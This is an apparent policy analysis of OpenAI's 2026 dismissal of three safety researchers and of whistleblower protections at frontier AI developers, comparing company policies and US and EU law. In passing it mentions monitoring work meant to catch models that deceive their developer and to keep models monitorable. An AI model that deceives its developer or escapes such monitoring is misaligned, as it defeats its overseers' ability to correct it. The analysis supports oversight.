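OpenAI commented further in a post on X on 9 October, the day after the three published an open letter. It called the matter a "significant breach of trust", wrote that the dismissals "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out", and said it had never fired anyone for raising concerns. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026) reports that OpenAI also praised the three for "their willingness to speak up and challenge ideas". A research leader made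 the same points to staff in an internal memo.

OpenAI did not publicly describe the information, the procedures or the harm. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), which draws on reports by TechCrunch and CNBC, the company did not directly answer TechCrunch's questions about which policies the researchers had broken and how OpenAI protects employees who raise safety concerns.

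Employers often say little about why they dismissed someone, because the details may reveal secrets or help the other side in a lawsuit. OpenAI's silence is therefore weak evidence that it had no good reason for the dismissals.

OpenAI's statements are harder to reconcile on whether contact with METR was part of the misconduct. Forlini writes that OpenAI did not link the dismissals to the researchers' communication with METR. But a spokesperson told TechCrunch that the misconduct went "beyond sharing information with an outside AI evaluation group", which implies such sharing was at least part of it.

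### The researchers' account

The three described different reasons for their dismissals. Korbak said OpenAI's head of safety told him in a meeting that the company no longer trusted him, and a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. He said OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, though he wrote that talking to METR was his job.

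Balesni said OpenAI told him it had lost trust in him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". According to the letter, OpenAI executives and board members supported his work on a commitment between AI companies to keep their models monitorable. By the same account, he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

Wang wrote that OpenAI gave her access to an executive's email account for recruiting, and that the IT department did not remove it when she later asked. By her account, she accidentally opened a sensitive message and alerted the executive "within minutes", and OpenAI later gave the incident as its reason for firing her.

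The three addressed their letter to the board's Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. They denied leaking information about Astra to The Information or dealing with outside parties beyond what their jobs required. They said the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent and that internal policies "were being developed in real time". If so, Korbak may have had no settled rule to follow when he decided what METR could see.

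They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside safety auditors, to preserve its ability to monitor advanced models, and to stay open to discussion with other safety researchers. OpenAI said it agreed with these requests.

### Signal, personal phones and what followed

On 22 October The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's security staff had asked the researchers to unlock their personal phones, according to EconoTimes's summary of the report. The staff found that some of the researchers had used Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to chat with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside AI safety researcher, and had set the messages to disappear. OpenAI considered Signal an unapproved app but said that its use was not the only reason for the dismissals.

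Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reports that the company suspected the three researchers of leaking model designs to an outside expert, which they deny. It also reports that police had earlier arrested an OpenAI engineer for allegedly bugging a room where executives met. No known evidence connects the arrest to the researchers, but the arrest helps explain why the company might have become stricter about secrecy.

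Disappearing messages make the dispute harder to resolve because OpenAI cannot check what its staff revealed, and the staff cannot prove that they revealed nothing sensitive. Many people use such messages for ordinary privacy, and they also limit what a thief can read on a stolen phone.

The phone searches could discourage whistleblowers whether or not these dismissals were justified. A personal phone may contain messages to a lawyer, a regulator or a colleague who has made an anonymous report. Employees who have seen a coworker hand over a phone may decide not to contact any of these people, even though OpenAI's policy allows staff to go to a regulator without telling the company.

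The researchers worried that OpenAI would use their dismissals to justify ending its work with METR, but in November OpenAI named METR as one of four organisations that would assess its models from inside the company. As of early December 2026, no lawsuit by any of the three and no independent finding on the dismissals is publicly known.

### What the policy and the law protect

Whether OpenAI could lawfully punish the conduct at issue depends largely on who received the information. The table shows how OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy and the main US whistleblower laws apply to each act, including acts the researchers deny.

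| Act | OpenAI's policy | US whistleblower law |
|---|---|---|
| Giving METR information about the Hugging Face incident | Allowed if authorised, misconduct if not | No protection, because METR is a private body |
| Discussing model designs with an outside expert | Misconduct unless authorised | No protection |
| Leaking confidential information to The Information | Misconduct | No protection |
| Opening an executive's email by mistake | Depends on rules that OpenAI has not identified | Not a report |
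| Posting general safety concerns on X | Allowed if nothing is confidential, but protection is unclear | Usually no protection |
| Warning managers or executives | Protected if in good faith | Protected if it concerns a violation or, for some safety staff, a specific catastrophic danger |

The first row is the most troubling. OpenAI brought METR in to find out what had gone wrong, and METR probably understood the incident better than most government officials did. Yet neither California's whistleblower laws nor the federal laws on investor fraud protect a report to a private evaluator, and the stalled AI Whistleblower Protection Act would not change that.

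The result can seem arbitrary because protection may depend on who receives the evidence. The Straits Times, citing The Washington Post, reports that the Federal Trade Commission had just opened a broad investigation into safety practices at OpenAI and Anthropic. If Korbak had found evidence that OpenAI was breaking the law, he could probably have claimed protection for sending it to the commission, but if he had sent it to METR, the expert body he dealt with every day, he would have had to show that OpenAI had authorised him to do so.

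His best defence on the METR allegation may therefore have little to do with whistleblowing. He could argue that he did nothing wrong, because OpenAI told him to work closely with METR, his managers knew how he did it, and no rule forbade it. But in a state where most employment is at will, an employer can usually dismiss someone who has done nothing wrong.

A whistleblower claim would be more promising if the researchers had also warned someone inside the company. Korbak and Balesni probably count as covered employees under California's frontier AI law, because their work on monitoring helps catch models that deceive their developer. Whether Wang counts is less certain and would depend on what her role as a programme manager involved.

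They would still need to show that an internal warning met the law's conditions. A general objection that Astra was harder to monitor might not describe a "specific and substantial danger". A warning that OpenAI had dropped a monitoring step required by its published safety framework would be much stronger, because dropping it could violate the law. None of the three has publicly described making such a report or is publicly known to have used OpenAI's hotline.

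If one of them did make a protected report, their claim would not fail just because talking to METR was unprotected. OpenAI could still try to prove that it would have dismissed the person anyway for mishandling information.

### Retaliation or discipline

The timing looks bad for OpenAI. It dismissed three people who had criticised the industry in public that month, two of whom had helped investigate its most embarrassing accident. The news came two days after OpenAI's president signed the White House Accord, in which the company promised to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. Koch, who founded AIWI, and his co-authors see this as a sign that companies can't be trusted to police themselves. One of them had worked at a frontier developer, so they know the field well, but they are not neutral.

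The timing may also have an innocent explanation. The Hugging Face investigation gave Korbak and Balesni access to unusually sensitive material and a reason to discuss it with outsiders. If they were careless with it, that probably happened in those same weeks. The Straits Times also reported that other staff at OpenAI and Anthropic were speaking freely about the dangers of AI in September, so OpenAI had other critics it could have punished if that was its aim.

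The three say they were given different reasons for their dismissals. That would be expected if they had committed separate breaches of the rules, but also if management had been looking for excuses to remove people it already disliked.

Both accounts could be partly true. An executive annoyed by an employee's criticism may look harder for a broken rule and find one. California's contributing-factor test allows for such mixed motives.

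Several kinds of evidence would help to separate retaliation from ordinary discipline:

- the written instructions, if any, on what staff could share with METR
- the messages and documents that the three actually shared
- OpenAI's treatment of other employees who used Signal or opened an email by mistake
- the messages of the people who decided to dismiss them, including what they knew about any earlier warnings
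- the date on which the investigation began, and who asked for it

OpenAI probably has most of this information, which outsiders lack. Some of it should be easy to check. For example, Wang's request to the IT department and her message to the executive would normally leave dated records. A court could order OpenAI to produce such records, but the public might never see them if the dispute went to private arbitration. OpenAI could also let someone independent of management review the dismissals and publish the findings without revealing technical secrets.

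Whichever account is right, the effect on colleagues may be similar. Wang told staff that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next, without being told why". OpenAI denies this, but employees who don't know which rule their former colleagues broke can't be sure they are following it themselves.

### The executive who opposed a ChatGPT release

OpenAI had faced a similar accusation earlier in the year. In January 2026 it dismissed a senior safety executive who had opposed plans to allow erotica on ChatGPT. The Wall Street Journal made the dismissal public the next month. OpenAI said it had dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague. She called the allegation "absolutely false", according to a summary by the American radio station KFGO.

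California law would probably have given her objection to the product little protection. Erotica for adults is generally lawful, and its possible harms are not among the catastrophic risks in the state's frontier AI law. She might have had a claim if she had reported that the release would break a law, such as one protecting children. OpenAI's current policy, which took effect around the same time, would let her raise the matter as an AI safety concern, but Compliance could close the review on the ground that the right people were making the decision.

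A promise not to retaliate against whistleblowers cannot make them immune from complaints by others. Employers have a legal duty to deal with discrimination, and people who report it are also protected from retaliation. If the male colleague complained of discrimination, OpenAI had to take the complaint seriously even though the person accused had criticized a product launch.

Still, a complaint about a colleague's behaviour is a convenient reason to remove a critic, because the company can cite privacy and refuse to discuss it. OpenAI dismissed her after she had opposed the release, but the timing does not establish that her opposition was the reason. To judge OpenAI's motive, an outsider would need to know when the discrimination complaint arose, who investigated it and whether OpenAI had dismissed other executives over similar findings.

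### Leopold Aschenbrenner and the 2024 leak allegation

Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal in April 2024 resembles the October 2026 case more closely. He was on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI dismissed him and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking confidential information. Silicon UK wrote at the time that the dismissals followed an internal investigation and that it was unclear what they had allegedly leaked.

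The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*, which like Silicon UK relies on reporting by The Information, describes the dismissals as following a power struggle. Aschenbrenner was an ally of Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had taken part in the failed attempt to remove Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023. A third possible motive for dismissing Aschenbrenner is therefore his loyalties, rather than his views on safety.

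The commentary *OpenAI 8 the right to warn* goes through in detail the account Aschenbrenner gave in a podcast interview two months later. He said he had written a memo warning that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets, and had sent it to board members after a security incident. He said the company gave him a formal warning for this and later told him that the memo was one reason it had dismissed him instead of warning him again. He also said the alleged leak was a document on future safety measures that he had shared with three outside researchers for comment, after checking it for sensitive material. OpenAI has denied that his security concerns led to his dismissal.

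In 2026, a memo like his, warning directors that someone could steal a model's weights, could be a protected disclosure under California's frontier AI law if the danger was grave enough or the weak security broke the law. That law did not exist in April 2024. Sharing a document with outside researchers had no protection then and has none now, even if the document contained nothing secret.

In both cases, OpenAI accused safety researchers of sharing too much with outside experts, and the researchers replied that they had removed anything sensitive and that safety research works this way. OpenAI may be using secrecy rules to get rid of critics, but safety researchers also have more reason than most staff to talk to outsiders, so they would often be among those dismissed for leaks even if the company enforced its rules fairly. Telling these explanations apart would require knowing how many other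 employees OpenAI dismissed for similar conduct.

### How often whistleblowers suffer retaliation

A 2026 study of 30 whistleblower cases in other industries is too small to show precisely how likely retaliation is. It found that between 57 and 67 per cent of the whistleblowers, or about 17 to 20 people, suffered retaliation. Even if the 30 had been a random sample of all whistleblowers, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere between roughly 40 and 80 per cent.

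Known cases are unlikely to be a random sample. If an engineer tells her manager that a test is missing, and the manager thanks her and runs it, nobody outside the team hears about it. If the manager fires her instead, she may sue or speak to a journalist. The share of known cases that involve retaliation will therefore usually be higher than the risk faced by an ordinary employee who raises a concern.

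Kohn and colleagues found that over 90 per cent of people who brought retaliation cases had reported internally. This figure does not measure the risk of retaliation for reporting internally. To estimate that risk, a prospective whistleblower would need to know what share of all internal reporters their companies punished.

The share of punished employees who reported internally can differ greatly from the risk of being punished for reporting internally. As a hypothetical example, suppose 10,000 employees report a concern inside their companies and 200 go to a regulator, and employers punish 5 per cent of the first group and 25 per cent of the second. They would then punish 500 internal reporters and 50 external ones. About 91 per cent of the people punished would have reported internally, even though going to the regulator was five times as risky. With other numbers, internal reporting could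 be the riskier choice, and the figure from Kohn and colleagues is compatible with either case.

Some employees stay silent because they fear retaliation, so even a perfect count of those who report concerns would leave them out. If the silent employees judge their managers correctly, those who speak up work for safer managers on average, and their experience understates the risk to those who don't. The definition of retaliation also affects the results, because a study that counts isolation by colleagues will find far more of it than one that counts only dismissals.

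Nobody outside the AI companies has the numbers needed to calculate how often employees are punished for raising safety concerns. The OpenAI dismissals are a handful of known cases, and the number of employees who have raised such concerns there without being punished could be a dozen or a thousand. AIWI wants companies to publish the share of whistleblowers who leave after reporting. A much higher rate than among similar colleagues would be a warning sign, though it would not show why anyone left.

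### Whether to report internally first

The National Whistleblower Center advises insiders to avoid internal channels, partly because company lawyers often run them. Management also learns from an internal report who is unhappy and gains time to prepare a case against them. Reporting internally may also leave the employee with fewer rights, as Paul Somers found when he lost his Dodd-Frank claim against Digital Realty.

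The advice suits an employee who has discovered fraud better than one who is worried that a model is dangerous. A regulator can investigate and punish fraud, and sometimes pay the person who reported it. But if an engineer believes her company is about to release a dangerous model without breaking any law, the Attorney General may have no power to stop it. The company can delay the release immediately, so an internal report may be the only one that works in time.

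The research linking more internal reports to fewer fines and lawsuits measured outcomes for companies, not for the employees who reported, so it offers those employees little reassurance. A company might avoid a lawsuit because an employee warned it about a problem, and her manager might still block her promotion for giving the warning.

California's law allows a covered employee to report to the Attorney General and to her manager on the same day. If the report also concerns securities fraud, she should write to the SEC first. She gives up some of the goodwill that a purely internal report might earn, but she has dated proof of what she reported.

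She also has to decide whether to give her name. An anonymous report makes it harder for a manager to punish her, but it can also make retaliation harder to prove, because she would have to show that the people who dismissed her knew or suspected she had made it. A named, written report has the opposite effect. If she mainly fears dismissal, anonymity probably protects her better. If her manager already knows what she thinks, as OpenAI's leaders knew what the three researchers thought, she has little anonymity to lose and is better off putting the warning in writing.

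## How the policies and laws compare on coverage, independence and equity

None of the six main policies and laws is known to mention a whistleblower's shares, and only the EU's Whistleblower Directive requires a company to appoint someone impartial to handle reports. The table compares all six. Google's row draws on its code of conduct and the answers recorded in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), because Google has not published its full policy.

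| | People covered | Concerns covered | Permitted recipients | Who investigates | Equity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's policy | Employees, interns, contractors; former staff only in the EU | Misconduct; any good-faith AI safety concern | Managers, Compliance, hotline and other internal teams; government bodies | Usually Compliance or another internal team; safety concerns get only a review | No mention |
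| Anthropic's policy | Employees and board members; possibly evaluators and research partners | Breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) | Hotline, email, the Responsible Scaling Officer or another executive; outside recipients unclear | The officer, or a senior leader the reporter names | Ban on hindering "earned benefits"; no known mention of shares |
| Google's code of conduct | Employees and extended workforce | Exact wording unknown; lawbreaking and credible safety concerns, by its survey answers | Internal channels; also regulators and journalists, by its survey answers | Unknown from the code; staff who need no approval to investigate executives, by its survey answers | Unknown |
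| California's SB 53 | Employees who manage the risk of critical safety incidents | Specific catastrophic dangers; violations of the Act | Attorney General, federal authorities, superiors, covered colleagues who can investigate | The developer, through its own process; possibly the Attorney General | No mention of reporters' shares |
| Proposed federal act | Current and former employees and independent contractors | Federal violations involving AI, failures to respond to dangers, security lapses | Superiors, colleagues with authority, regulators, law enforcement, Congress | No rule for the concern itself; the Labor Department handles retaliation | No mention; double back pay |
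| EU Directive | Almost anyone who learns of a breach through work | Breaches of listed EU laws, including the AI Act | Company channel, authorities; the public in three situations | An impartial person or department, or an authority | No mention; full compensation |

Broad protections often come with limits. The Directive protects the most people, but only when they report breaches of EU law. OpenAI accepts the widest range of safety concerns, but its staff may be unable to enforce the policy in court.

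A narrow definition of who qualifies can defeat a large share of claims. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, an AIWI analysis by Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), recounts what happened under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protected employees of listed companies. Two senators who had written the provision complained that the Labor Department read it so narrowly that more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases were dismissed, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary. Congress then amended the law. California courts could face similar disputes over who is a covered employee.

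In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute scored the companies on two measures relevant to independence. It gave OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta 6 out of 10 for naming an independent recipient of reports, Anthropic 4 and xAI 2. For a separate channel for complaints about executives, it gave Google DeepMind 10, Anthropic 7, OpenAI and Meta 5, and xAI 0. These scores predate the current OpenAI and Anthropic policies.

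### An engineer with $3 million at stake

Suppose an engineer in San Francisco works for a large frontier developer that is not listed on a stock exchange. She tests models for biological risk, so California's law covers her. She learns that her colleagues released a model without running a test that the company's published safety framework requires before every release. She has $2 million in vested equity and another $1 million that will vest in equal monthly instalments over two years.

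If the company dismisses her, she forfeits the unvested $1 million. If her equity agreement allows the company to cancel vested equity, as OpenAI's documents once did, she could also lose the other $2 million. The company could instead let her keep her vested equity but exclude her from tender offers. She would still have $2 million on paper, but her loss would depend on the price when she could sell. If the price had halved by then, she would have lost $1 million by being excluded. If it had doubled, she would have more than colleagues who sold early, but she could not have used the money in the meantime to pay a lawyer.

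The company has the same power over her equity no matter whom she tells. Her choice does affect who decides what to do about the test, and whether she has a whistleblower claim if the company punishes her.

| She tells | Who decides about the test | Whistleblower claim in California | Equity at risk without such a claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her manager | The manager and senior executives | Yes | None |
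| The hotline | Compliance staff or a designated officer | Yes, almost certainly | None |
| The Attorney General | The Attorney General, who can sue the company | Yes | None |
| A private evaluator | The company | No | Up to $3 million |
| A journalist | The company, perhaps under public pressure | No | Up to $3 million |

Having a claim does not guarantee that she would recover all $3 million, because she would still have to win her case.

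### Telling a manager or the hotline

Her manager could order the test the same afternoon, so this is the quickest route if the manager takes her seriously. California law requires large developers to comply with their own published frameworks, so skipping the test is a violation even if her colleagues forgot it. She can look for evidence in the company's public summaries, because a large developer that releases a new frontier model must summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk and the other steps it took to follow its framework. If the summary lists the missing test, the company has probably made a false statement as well.

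California's law may also get her a better procedure inside the company. Under OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), a breach of an internal AI safety policy counts as misconduct only if it is intentional, but a violation of a law on AI safety counts even if it is unintentional. If the missing test is in a framework that OpenAI published to comply with California's law, even an accidental omission should lead to an investigation with deadlines. She would be wise to point this out in her report, since Compliance might otherwise treat the omission as a safety concern and only review it.

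An employee who reports a concern only to her manager might not trigger Anthropic's duties under its Responsible Scaling Policy to investigate and to inform the board, because a line manager may not be one of the recipients the company offers in that policy.

If her manager dismisses her instead, a court or a private arbitrator will decide whether the company retaliated. She misses about $42,000 in vesting equity for each month away from work. If a judge temporarily reinstated her after three months, she would have missed $125,000. Without temporary reinstatement, an 18-month case would cost her $750,000, and she would need her job back to earn the remaining $250,000.

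Gitau and colleagues call the case law on unvested equity unsettled, so even the federal bill's double back pay might not cover this loss.

The hotline lets her report anonymously but does not reduce how much she could lose. At OpenAI, Compliance would decide how to handle the report. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer would decide, unless she named someone else.

Using a hotline also creates a small legal uncertainty. SB 53 protects reports to superiors and to other covered employees who can investigate. A compliance officer whose job is to handle complaints may not be a covered employee, and an operator at an outside hotline firm is not. A court would probably protect the engineer anyway, because SB 53 requires large developers to provide an anonymous channel and directs that its provisions be "liberally construed". California's general whistleblower law also protects reports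 of violations to any employee with authority to investigate. The uncertainty would be more serious if she had reported a danger that broke no law, because the general law does not cover such reports.

### Writing to the Attorney General

Of the five recipients, only the Attorney General is both independent of the company and able to penalise it. The state can seek up to $1 million for a failure to follow the framework, the same amount as the unvested equity the engineer would forfeit if the company fired her. The Act gives her no share of the penalty, so she would have to bring her own case to get her job or her equity back. The Attorney General could also decide not to pursue the missing test.

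OpenAI's policy permits this report, but she does not need to rely on that promise because a statute protects her. SB 53 might not protect her if the customer is a federal agency, because it does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with the terms of a contract between a federal body and the developer. The company might argue that a secrecy clause in a defence contract creates such a conflict, but it would have to show that the conflict is real.

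### Telling an evaluator or a journalist

If an employee contacts a private evaluator such as METR without authorisation, no California or federal whistleblower law protects her. OpenAI also lists the use of unapproved communication channels as an example of misconduct, so it could dismiss an employee for using an unapproved app as well as for what she said.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests AI models, could count as a "federal authority" under SB 53, which does not define the term. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute gave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind full marks for protecting reports to public AI safety bodies such as this one. An engineer who wants a technical opinion would therefore be much safer asking a government tester than a private one.

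If the company dismisses her for telling a private evaluator, she forfeits her unvested $1 million and has no whistleblower claim. Her vested $2 million depends on her equity agreement and any promise the company has made. OpenAI has promised not to cancel vested units, but it is not known to have promised that critics can always take part in tender offers. At a listed company such as Alphabet, she could sell her vested shares on the exchange, so dismissal would probably cost her only the unvested $1 million.

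When an employee speaks to a journalist, her protection depends largely on what she reveals. If she says only that the company is careless about testing, she has not disclosed confidential information, and Anthropic has promised not to impose non-disparagement terms that would discourage her from saying so. But that promise concerns contracts, and the RSP's promise against retaliation appears in its rules on internal reports. Neither clearly bars Anthropic from dismissing a current employee for giving a newspaper interview.

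Under OpenAI's policy, giving the journalist the confidential test records would be misconduct, and no US whistleblower law is likely to protect her if she does it. Google told the Future of Life Institute that it protects people who go to accredited journalists after internal channels fail, but outsiders cannot read that policy, and she would be risking $3 million by relying on it. EU law might protect a colleague in Dublin who gave the journalist the same records after an authority had failed to act.

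Leaking the records could also weaken a claim based on an earlier protected report. Suppose an employee writes to the Attorney General on Monday, gives the records to a newspaper on Friday, and loses her job the next week. The company must prove that it would have dismissed her even without the letter, and the leak is strong evidence that it would have.

### Where policy and law leave gaps

Company policies are most useful when nobody has broken a rule. If the team did run the test but a product manager thinks it was too easy, California's whistleblower laws do not protect her objection. OpenAI's policy covers it, and so does Google's if the company's survey answers are accurate. But if her employer fires her anyway, she has only its promise to rely on.

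Once someone can identify a broken rule, the law protects the engineer better than company policies do, because a court can reinstate her and make the company justify her dismissal. No company policy offers anything similar. She can improve her position by citing the section of the framework and the missing test. If she writes only that testing looks rushed, the company can call it a difference of opinion.

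Neither company policy nor US law gives her dependable protection for telling a private evaluator or giving a journalist confidential evidence. Neither clearly protects her from exclusion from a tender offer, although excluding her because of a protected report would probably be unlawful. Gitau and colleagues propose several amendments to the federal bill that would help:

- Congress would explicitly add equity to the remedies.
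- Courts would presume retaliation if a company punished someone within 90 days of a protected report, unless the company proved otherwise.
- The Labor Department could fine a company up to 1 per cent of its worldwide revenue for each violation.
- The law would protect public disclosure if other reports had failed or would be futile, or if the danger was imminent and serious.
- It would cover anyone with access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement, including an evaluator's staff.

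The proposed fine would be the biggest change for a company. A developer with $500 million in revenue, the smallest that could count as large in California, could be fined up to $5 million, compared with $10,000 under the state's existing penalty for retaliation. The last amendment would protect an evaluator's staff when they report a developer, but it would not make the evaluator a protected recipient. The engineer who sent METR her concerns would therefore still need to show that the disclosure was authorised or that it met the conditions for going public.

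### A direct line to independent directors

The people inside the company who decide what to do about the missing test usually answer to the executives who released the model. A company could change this by sending reports of framework breaches to a director who has no management role. Sarbanes-Oxley already requires listed companies to do something similar for accounting complaints. The director would read the engineer's report before anyone in management summarised it, and the board could order a halt to the release.

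This reform would be easy to write into a policy, but a director who receives a report also needs a way to investigate it. Schuett points out that non-executive directors work part-time and rely on executives for information. A director with no staff might have to ask the head of safety whether the test took place, and the head of safety may have approved the release. The board would therefore need a budget for an outside lawyer and a technical expert, who would need access to sensitive records.

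A direct line would also attract complaints about pay, managers and office politics. Someone would have to sort them, and if that person worked for the chief executive, the line would lose much of its independence. The company could limit these complaints by reserving the line for breaches of the safety framework and complaints about executives.

### An internal audit team

An internal audit team like the one Schuett recommends could give the board the staff it lacks. The auditors could inspect the test records without sending them outside the company, report the case to the board and advise the engineer on her next steps. Schuett found no frontier developer that seemed, from public information, to have such a team.

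The main drawbacks of auditing are delays and a shortage of qualified people. OpenAI spent six months on safety research and risk assessment before it released GPT-4 in 2023, and Schuett thinks auditors who found flaws in that work might have added weeks or months. The delay could be worthwhile, since rushed releases can also hurt a company. Few people know both auditing and advanced AI, so a company would have to train auditors in AI or AI specialists in auditing.

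Schuett acknowledges that internal auditors do not typically receive whistleblower reports. If they also investigated the reports, they could not credibly check whether the reporting system worked, because they would be judging their own work. Someone outside the company would have to check it.

### Outside compliance reviews

In an outside compliance review, an independent firm checks whether a developer has followed its own safety framework. A reviewer could list the steps the framework requires, ask for proof of each one and discover that the biological test had no result. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) cite evidence in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* that employees perform better when they expect an audit, and that they may tell reviewers about problems they have not shared with senior managers. A review could therefore help the engineer by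 finding the missing result without a complaint from her.

No single type of firm is well suited to the work. Homewood and colleagues rate the large accounting firms highly for their experience with compliance reviews and for handling sensitive information, but poorly for AI expertise. Evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research have the AI expertise but no experience with compliance reviews. A company could hire one of each, but this would cost more and cause some confusion over who is responsible for the result.

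The reviewers also need access to secrets, which creates a security risk. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at listed companies between 2000 and 2020, though this figure doesn't measure how often reviewers are to blame. Developers can reduce the risk by keeping documents in a secure room and recording which files reviewers open.

A reviewer may also miss problems or be too lenient. Reviewing firms want to keep large clients, and an evaluator that sells other services to the developer has a further conflict of interest. Employees may hold back because they fear retaliation or do not know whether their confidentiality agreements allow them to speak. Equity can also discourage them, because a successful release can make their shares more valuable. A colleague with $3 million in company shares has a financial reason not to mention the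 missing test, even if nobody threatens him.

A review's value also depends on how thorough it is. In the simplest version that Homewood and colleagues describe, the company hires an accounting firm, relies on documents such as organisation charts and announces only that a review took place. In the most thorough version, reviewers examine technical systems every 12 months, and the company publishes a summary of the findings and delays certain releases until it complies in key areas. Only the second version would have much chance of finding the missing test. Even then, a yearly review could come eleven months after the release, so it cannot replace a channel for urgent reports.

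Anthropic commits to an outside review of its main procedures about once a year. When outsiders review its Risk Reports, the company bars reviewers with a financial interest in Anthropic and requires its Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve the choice of reviewer. The RSP does not set these conditions for the yearly compliance review, where they would be just as useful.

According to a California Assembly analysis, an earlier version of SB 53 would have required such reviews through annual third-party audits of developers' compliance with their own safety protocols, starting in 2030 to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow. Legislators later dropped the requirement to address opponents' concerns, according to another Assembly analysis.

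### Who controls the reporter's equity

The three designs would work best together. Auditors could investigate the engineer's report within days, an independent director could stop the release, and outside reviewers could later check a sample of closed cases. Using all three would be expensive for a small developer, which could start with the director and a budget for outside help.

None of this would protect her equity if management still decided who could sell. Even if an auditor confirmed that she was right about the test, the finance department could leave her out of the next tender offer. A company could prevent this by requiring independent directors to approve any decision to dismiss a whistleblower, cancel their equity or exclude them from a sale. The rule would need to cover at least one tender offer, which at OpenAI may mean lasting a year or more. The Future of Life Institute's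 standard is to monitor for retaliation for at least 12 months after an investigation closes, and every company it graded in December 2025 scored zero on that standard.
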